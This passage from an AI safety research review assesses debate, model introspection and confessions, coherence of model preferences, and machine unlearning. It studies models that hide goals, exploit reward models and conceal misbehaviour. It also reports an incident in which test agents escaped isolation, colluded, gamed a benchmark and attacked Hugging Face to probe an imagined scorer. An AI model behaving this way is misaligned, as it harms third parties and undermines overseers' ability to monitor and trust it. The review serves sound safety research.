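Critique by an independent model should get higher priority. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, it captured almost all of debate's benefit with fewer speeches. Earlier work found that model-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code, although models sometimes invent problems. So far, the independent critic has been another copy of the same model, which may share the proposer's blind spots, so experiments with a different model as critic would be worth running early. Longer debates should get lower priority for now as a way to judge finished answers, but not as a training method.

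Developers should also test the critic's advantage before they rely on debate. They could give the critic and the unaided judge the same sample of problems with known answers, compare their accuracy, and read transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says. This test is nearly a conditional priority already, because a team could decide in advance to use a different method wherever the critic has no advantage. The test is much harder to run on creative writing or research proposals, which have few known answers and are where Elasky and colleagues ultimately want to use debate.

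Weak-to-strong research deserves more computing time, but it should focus less on the standard language tasks and more on reward modelling, tests at production scale and student models that can imitate their supervisors well. A high recovery score should not be used to justify cutting oversight research until weak-to-strong training and oversight methods have been tested together.

OpenAI included weak-to-strong generalization in the plan for its Superalignment team, which it closed in 2024. OpenAI researchers also trained critic models to help people find bugs in code. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, moved to Anthropic and continued part of the agenda there in the experiment with agents.

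Google DeepMind ran the 2024 tests with weaker judges. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked on those tests, also co-wrote the theory of prover-estimator debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

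This activity is weak evidence that experimental results changed anyone's priorities. Irving co-wrote the original proposal for debate, both of the theory papers and the safety case, so much of the work comes from someone who already believed in the approach. The study of when a critic helps came from Palaestra Research, with support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

The UK institute's argument depends on debate producing a reward signal that developers can trust, and on assumptions about training and obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues tested a small part of the first requirement on problems with checkable answers, and debate failed to improve the signal in two of five critic-judge pairings. To use the argument, a developer would have to show that debate improves the signal with its own critic and judge.

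## Introspection: whether models can be asked about themselves

Asking a model whether its work is sound would take far less effort than using debate to find out. Auditors already question models about their goals, OpenAI has trained a model to confess when it breaks its instructions, and Anthropic has trained language models to describe activations in English. Researchers who study AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) want to know whether a model's statements about its feelings are evidence of anything.

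Much of this work would be more useful if models could introspect, that is, report their internal states in a way that depends on those states. Experiments since 2024 suggest that they sometimes can for some simple states.

### What makes a report introspective

A model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because it was trained to. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) therefore requires a report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would have been different if the state it describes had been different. The state must also influence the report internally, rather than through the model's own outputs. A model that concludes from its own strange answers that someone has jailbroken it doesn't meet this requirement, because an outsider could read the same answers and reach the same conclusion.

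Lindsey's last condition is that the model represents the fact that it is in the state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins with the natural opening, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The answer is accurate and depends on the state, but the model may not have recognised that it was in that state. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

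Some uses of self-reports don't need all four conditions. An accurate confession is useful even if the model wrote it by rereading its own transcript. But an auditor looking for a goal that has not yet affected behaviour needs a report that is grounded and internal.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have information about themselves that other models can't learn from the same data. One task was to predict the second character of a model's answer to a prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent and Llama 36.6. After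 further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

The advantage in self-prediction disappeared on a question closer to safety. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o was slightly better at predicting this about Llama, at 76.5 per cent. Models also failed to predict properties of their longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts its answer by briefly simulating it, which might work for a single word but not for a page of text.

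A model may also predict itself well simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this in 21 open models, without any fine-tuning. For pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, they measured a model's preference directly, as

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2),

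and also asked the model which sentence was better English. If models introspect, their answers should match their own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Although the models did well by both methods, the two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

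Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, so this doesn't refute their result. But it counts against assuming that a model without that training draws on special access when it answers questions about itself. A good follow-up would repeat the 2024 experiment with a nearly identical model as the rival predictor.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's main experiment tests grounding by changing the model's internal state. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "bread," and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the model's activations in a new conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

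Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words. The same vectors did not make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards agreement. But the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

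In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say the word. Models usually called it an accident. When he had also planted the matching concept in the model's internal state earlier in the conversation, models were more likely to say they had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. So the reports seem to depend on earlier internal states, but anyone who can alter those states can also make the reports wrong.

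Other researchers have reproduced the detection effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that an injection raises the probability of a "yes" even when the model writes that it noticed nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reviews several more studies. Vogel found that the effect in one Qwen model depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. Rivera and Africa used light fine-tuning to raise detection to up to 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms, and the model named 71.2 per cent of concepts it had not seen in training.

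The main objection is that models may only be detecting that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* cites work in which models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the text they were reading. This matters more for safety than the detection rate does, because a model that detects only oddities could notice every planted concept and still miss every hidden goal. A planted concept doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas a goal acquired in training is part of the model's normal processing.

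### Self-assessment after harmful training

Models with emergent misalignment offer a more natural test. Vaugrante and colleagues found that such models' ratings of themselves tracked how misaligned they were. Weckauff and colleagues gave each model they trained descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which was more like it. Whether the models' answers tracked how misaligned they were depended on the training data.

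Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description of themselves in 96 to 100 per cent of runs. Models trained on insecure code, or on harmful legal or security advice, chose the aligned one every time. Yet for 65 to 97 per cent of questions, these three models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The insecure-code model picked out its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time, but its most harmful ones only 14 per cent.

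Even the correct reports may not be introspective. A model that has taken on a malicious character can call itself malicious because such a character would, without examining its own internal states. A monitor could still use the report, but a monitor that relied on models choosing between descriptions of themselves would pass three harmful models as safe. Finer-grained questions were better at detecting the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three models rated their misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 before the harmful training.

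### Descriptions of activations and invented detail

Researchers can also train a separate system to describe a model's activations, instead of questioning the model itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced such a system at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbalizer turns an activation into an English description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone, with training that rewards close reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents these descriptions as easier to read than the outputs of sparse autoencoders, which need further interpretation.

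Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed even without the model's training data, which partly answers DeepMind's objection that earlier auditing exercises could turn into searches for suspicious documents. According to Noqta's news report *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

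The weakness is that training rewards good reconstruction, which does not by itself require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. The developers keep the text in fluent English by other means, but fluent text can still be false. In a test described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model given a description picked the right activation out of 40 in 95.0 per cent of cases, and in 94.9 per cent after the experimenters made one claim in each description false. A false claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of some other activation, so removing it would barely improve the reward.

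In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that training makes descriptions of activations better at predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported detail. They propose rewarding a description for capturing a range of possible activations instead of a single one. In three families of models, this kept the gains and slowed the growth of invented detail. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They built tests based on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that has silently fabricated something. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but further training could lower some of them. Developers should therefore decide when to stop training based on audit results, not reconstruction error.

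### How much a model could report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked which internal representations a model is able to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, now or later in the text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

averaged over a thousand prompts. Applying the model's usual output step to J_ℓh gives a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, dispose the model to say. The researchers call the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can express its J-space component.

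Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby. They then split the representation of each concept in two. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest did so only 5 per cent of the time. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so some of this gap follows from how the J-space is defined. Less predictably, the same component supports reasoning. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

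The model's answers can also leave out what the lens shows. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin by choosing an option it disliked, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model then argued for that option. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and hide this, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on neutral prompts like a multiplication problem, but they never appeared in the comparison model. These results are promising for auditing, but the researchers knew which words to look for, and the standard lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. An honest model might also be unable to report a goal stored mostly outside its J-space.

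The paper's title alludes to a theory of human consciousness that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. They comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), after several exchanges with Lindsey, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their queries. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has experiences.

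Asking models about their welfare is harder still, because nobody can check the answer and training can easily change it. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 examples of an assistant claiming to be conscious. The models then expressed different preferences on other matters, including a stronger dislike of changes to their persona. Such statements are weak evidence about a model's internal states until someone can show which states they depend on.

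### Confessions and the incentive to misreport

A model that can report its misbehaviour may still have an incentive not to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, which a judge scores only for honesty. Admitting to cheating raises the confession's score without changing the answer's. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that OpenAI's researchers added this step to 25 per cent of GPT-5's training in the experiment.

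eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives an average false-negative rate of 4.4 per cent across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is the chance that the model misbehaves and also fails to confess, so it depends on how often the model misbehaves. If it did so in 20 per cent of cases, 4.4 per cent would mean that it hid 22 per cent of its misbehaviour. The contribution of training also seems to be small. The paper's abstract, in FeedBagel's *Training Large Language Models for Honesty Through Self-Reported Confessions*, says that models often confessed honestly and that this "modestly improves with training".

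OpenAI argues that even if a lie fools the judge half the time, honesty will earn the most reward as long as the judge can verify an honest confession more than half the time. Its researchers expect confessions to be easy to verify, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence. This is reasonable for a rigged test in a piece of code, but less convincing for a hidden motive, which may leave no evidence. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), describe it as a hypothesis that this training will produce maximally honest confessions.

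Gurnee and colleagues found that training a model's reports can also change its behaviour. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. It then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "ethical" appeared in the lens. This is a reason to study such training further, but those words would then be weaker evidence of good intentions, because training had put them there.

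### What to do at each level of reliability

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and asks the model whether it has one. Lindsey found no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, so assume that a model without a hidden goal answers "yes" 3 per cent of the time. The other rates below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for hidden goals.

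| Quality of the self-report | Chance that a model with a hidden goal says so | Chance of a hidden goal after "yes" | Chance of a hidden goal after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the goal | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Sometimes right | 20% | 43% | 8% |
| Usually right | 95% | 78% | 0.6% |
| Able to report, but always conceals | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If a model's reports about its internal states are unrelated to those states, researchers should stop using the reports as evidence and work on behavioural tests and reading activations instead. On present evidence, this applies to models' statements about their own welfare.

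A report that is sometimes right is useful for finding leads. A "yes" raises the auditor's estimate from 10 to 43 per cent, which justifies a closer look with other methods, but a "no" barely changes the estimate and isn't enough to certify the model. At this level, audits that use self-reports or descriptions of activations should get higher priority, as should tests with known answers that measure how often those reports and descriptions are wrong. No other safety work should get lower priority as a result. Reports of planted concepts reach this level without special training, and trained descriptions of activations probably belong here too.

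If models' self-reports became usually right about goals and motives that arise in ordinary training, researchers would have less reason to trace a model's circuits to find what they could learn by asking it. Interviews with models about their welfare would deserve serious funding. Lindsey suggests that interpretability researchers might then turn mainly to building "lie detectors" for self-reports. This comes close to setting a priority that depends on a finding, though he doesn't say how reliable introspection would have to be.

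Better introspection does not help with a model that conceals its goals, and it might make concealment easier by helping the model recognise that its goals differ from its developers'. Some researchers should therefore work specifically on models' incentives to report their goals honestly, however well models can introspect. They could train some models to hide a known goal, as a hostile team would, and measure whether confession training or a lens still reveals it. A finding that a model has no hidden goal can count towards certifying it only if the method used has passed such tests.

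### Who has acted on the results

Anthropic has done the most in this area. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* describes Lindsey as the company's "model psychiatry lead", so the work has an established place there. The activation descriptions and the workspace paper followed within a year of his experiment, though Anthropic had not given up sparse autoencoders. OpenAI's confession work shows that the company tried the idea on a large model, but not that it moved people from other work.

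Individual researchers offer clearer examples. Mahowald, who co-wrote the negative study of grammar, later replicated concept planting with Lederman and tested whether a simpler mechanism could explain it. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni found that probes based on sparse autoencoders rarely beat ordinary ones, and a year later he was a lead author of the natural language autoencoder paper. The later work looks like a response to the earlier result, although he may have had other reasons for it.

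## Coherent preferences: whether models have goals that alignment methods could target

An auditor who asks a model about its hidden goals assumes that it has some. Alignment researchers who want to find and edit a model's goals make the same assumption, as do those who work on corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down. If a model has no stable goals, this work has no target, and the model's failures will look more like accidents than deliberate plans. Researchers have tested the assumption by checking whether a model's choices are consistent with one another and whether its mistakes all favor the same outcome.

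### What a utility function requires

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that an agent prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number. Such a function exists only if the agent's choices are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. The choices should also stay the same when someone rewords the question or changes the order of the options, because otherwise the function reflects how the question was asked as much as what the model prefers.

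Language models do not answer the same way every time, so researchers use a version that allows for noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treat the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.8, and the variances add up to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, whose root is 1. The model therefore picks x with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79 per cent of the time. With standard deviations twice as large it would pick x only about 66 per cent of the time, although the ranking would be the same.

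In practice, researchers work backwards from a model's choices. They record many choices, find the means and variances that fit them best, and check whether these predict choices they had set aside. They can also measure how consistently a model follows a ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for a ranking of seven moral principles. The looser one requires the model to follow a single order at least half the time on every pair, and the stricter one at least 90 per cent of the time. The choice between x and y above would meet only the looser standard.

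### Forced choices and exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, and asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and averaged the answers across both orders of the options.

More capable models gave more coherent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities predicted new choices better as models grew, and linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

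The best-known results are the exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N units,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and calculated how many units of one good were worth as much as one unit of another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

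An extreme exchange rate can come from a slight preference. If a is the same for both countries, the rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. A rate of ten to one requires a difference in b of 2.3 if a is 1, but only 0.23 if a is 0.1. A model with a small a, which hardly responds to the number of lives, could therefore produce an extreme rate because it mildly favours one country's name.

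*Utility Engineering* also proposes utility control, an agenda for changing a model's utilities directly. In a first attempt, the researchers simulated a citizens' assembly by having a large model play six Americans per question, with profiles drawn from census data. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias fell. But its open-ended answers matched its highest-utility option only 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6. This shows that training can change a model's forced choices, but it is weaker evidence that training changed a goal, because the fitted utilities predicted so little of what this model chose freely.

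### What a neutral option changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced the model to lean one way, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries.

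Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They found that a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever option it stands for, and that averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 result. But if the model consistently broke ties by content, for example by always choosing the poorer country, its choices would look just like a ranking even after averaging.

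The neutral answers are hard to interpret too. A model trained to be tactful might say that all lives count equally regardless of how it would act, and Mazeika and colleagues noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright. So Khan and colleagues showed that the exchange rates depend on the format, but not that GPT-4o values lives equally. A better test would have the model allocate something scarce without telling it that its values are being studied.

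Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five models on an opinion survey. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its full text, often changed the responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in human answers. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed across seven languages, different option labels and added typing errors. The two results are compatible because all of Mazeika and colleagues' variations kept the forced choice, and the outcomes being compared differ so much in importance that the overall ranking could stay stable even if many close comparisons flipped.

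### Tests on newer models

Newer models still do well on the original kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which infers preferences from what models choose to do rather than what they say they prefer, again found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

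Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They kept only the sets whose order GPT-5.5 could recover. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and counted the cases in which no stronger version did worse than a weaker one.

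| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved every model's score, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The scores understate the models' coherence, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 9 per cent chance of going the wrong way, a model would pass about 57 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5.4's score with reasoning. However, a model that always chose the same side would pass without responding to the improvements at all. The failures are still hard to reconcile with a fully formed set of values, since a model can pass as long as better versions of a thing don't become less attractive to it.

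*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the utility model, which treats a language model's choices as one ranking plus noise. If that were right, a language model that usually prefers x to y and y to z should choose x over z at least as often as it chooses x over y or y over z. Every language model tested broke this rule on every dataset, by a larger margin than could be explained by noise of the same size for every outcome.

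However, Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes, so their model can break the rule too. If x, y and z have mean utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.4 and 0.3, the model predicts that x will be chosen over y 53 per cent of the time and y over z 95 per cent, but x over z only 63 per cent, even though there is a single ranking. The finding therefore rules out the simplest models of one ranking plus noise, including the Bradley–Terry model that developers commonly use to train reward models, but it does not by itself rule out Mazeika and colleagues' model.

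Other tests give mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no preference cycles, but the models violated a further condition, that adding a third option should not change the relative appeal of the first two. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave eight models trade-offs of increasing intensity. The intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choice in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario.

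For alignment, the most important question is whether the preferences guide action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between utility and behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences to make them work harder and found no reliable effect. A goal that a model will not work for is unlikely to be the kind that people worry about. The model's consistent answers may instead reflect the persona it has taken on.

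### Whether mistakes point the same way

Preferences about kayaks may have little to do with how a model goes wrong at work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore examined errors directly. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error.

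Suppose a test of a model's code scores a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If the code passes in 7 attempts out of 10, the mean squared error is 0.3. The squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7. If the code passes in 2 attempts out of 10, the same calculation gives 0.2. For a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model can become more "incoherent" by getting better at the task.

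The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI risk. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were substantially more incoherent but about equally successful. This is the study's best evidence, because the link between error-incoherence and the pass rate can't easily explain it.

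The effect of model size was less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate an algorithm that minimises a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

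Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will often fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important. They acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers and probably no badly specified rewards, and they worry that if the reward is wrong, a capable model's remaining errors would come mainly from pursuing that reward faithfully.

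The tasks also can't rule out scheming, because a schemer that answers science questions correctly adds nothing to either kind of error.

### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

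The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and within hours worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. But they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concludes that their main motive seemed to be finding clues about how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys.

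For several days, hundreds of agents divided up the work of deceiving one imagined scorer, even though some got in each other's way. "Hot mess" describes this behaviour poorly, because the agents consistently pursued an objective that nobody intended. Hägele and colleagues' tasks left out this kind of failure.

The agents' behaviour is much weaker evidence of lasting goals. They had a task, a score to earn and a limited budget, and each could have worked out from these that the scorer mattered. This doesn't show that the same model would care about scorers while helping a customer. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and describes those agents as often unreliable.

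Not all the agents put their own scores first, either. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, to gain information for the others, and METR found a general inclination to help "peers". Many of these agents already thought their own attempts were spoiled, so they had little to lose. Another agent removed its own experiment because it might have made the agent fail the task. Researchers could learn more by giving the same model similar work with no scorer, or work in which helping other agents clearly lowers its own score, and seeing which behaviour persists.

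### Which agendas depend on the answer

| If further tests find that | Higher priority | Lower priority |
|---|---|---|
| A model pursues the same goals across unrelated tasks | Detecting and editing goals, corrigibility | Relying on repeated attempts to average out errors |
| A model pursues an objective steadily, but only within a task | Reward design, tests for cheating, isolating agents from one another | Editing a model's general values |
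| A model's failures differ from one attempt to the next | Reliability, error correction, limiting the damage from accidents | Searching for a hidden goal behind each failure |

The evidence so far best supports the second row for agents and the third for many ordinary errors. Reward design therefore deserves more effort now. Using models as judges won't be enough, because their judgements can be inconsistent too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

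Work on utility control should wait until someone shows that utilities fitted to a model's questionnaire answers also predict its behaviour elsewhere. Corrigibility research has a stronger case for continued support. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed in the future, although they say this does not show that present models resist correction. Even an agent that pursues its objective only until the end of a task could still resist being shut down halfway through.

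### Why present incoherence is weak evidence about later systems

Developers have strong commercial reasons to remove the inconsistency that these studies measure, since customers want agents that finish long tasks reliably. Some methods already work. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent, and Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance without changing bias. Averaging is less useful for agents whose actions can't be undone. Ajavi and colleagues suggest using their test as a training signal to make agents more coherent, because they think people can't trust a system whose values don't fit together. If this succeeds, any bad values that remain will also become more consistent.

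Suppose someone thinks later systems are as likely as not to have stable goals of their own. They would expect today's models to be incoherent either way, say with probability 0.8 if later systems will have such goals and 0.95 if they won't. Seeing incoherence then lowers their estimate of the chance of stable goals only from 50 to about 46 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) Clear evidence of stable goals in present models would change the estimate much more, because such evidence would be surprising if later systems weren't going to have stable goals.

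Researchers who study these questions often start with a view. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, and the new study partly supports him. Other groups have reused the outcomes and procedure from *Utility Engineering*, but mostly to measure preferences, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has moved staff towards or away from goal editing because of the results. A laboratory could reasonably plan to move people from reward design to corrigibility if an objective measured in one kind of task predicted a model's behaviour in unrelated tasks that had no scorer.

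## Machine unlearning: what relearning says about removing knowledge

Some of what AI models know could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a jailbreak or a little further training can bring it out. Researchers developed machine unlearning to remove that knowledge instead. Its main attraction, according to Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, is that erasing knowledge after training is much cheaper and faster than training again. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that a single training run for the largest models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

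The case for unlearning depends on whether it removes knowledge from the model. Since 2024, relearning tests have shown that most methods only hide it.

### How a relearning test works

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text, a forget set about the dangerous subject and a retain set about everything else. The simplest method, gradient difference, minimises

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set),

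so the model gets worse at predicting the first and stays good at predicting the second. The number α sets how much the second matters. A stronger method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on forget texts towards a random direction and keeps its other activations close to what they were.

Afterwards the model does badly on questions about the forget set, either because the information has gone or because the model has stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with an example. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removed the answer, nobody could tell from the weights which year was right. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

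I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a test:

1. They collected facts that are almost impossible to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They applied an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They retrained the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. They tested it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining had left out.

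If the model can now answer questions about the held-out facts, the information must have been in its weights all along. Some earlier tests measured how much retraining it took to restore the knowledge, which left it unclear whether the model was recovering old information or learning it again.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pre-training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods tested, in unlearned models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other subjects. Even when stronger unlearning with RMU reduced accuracy on other subjects to 25 per cent, retraining recovered most of the unlearned dates.

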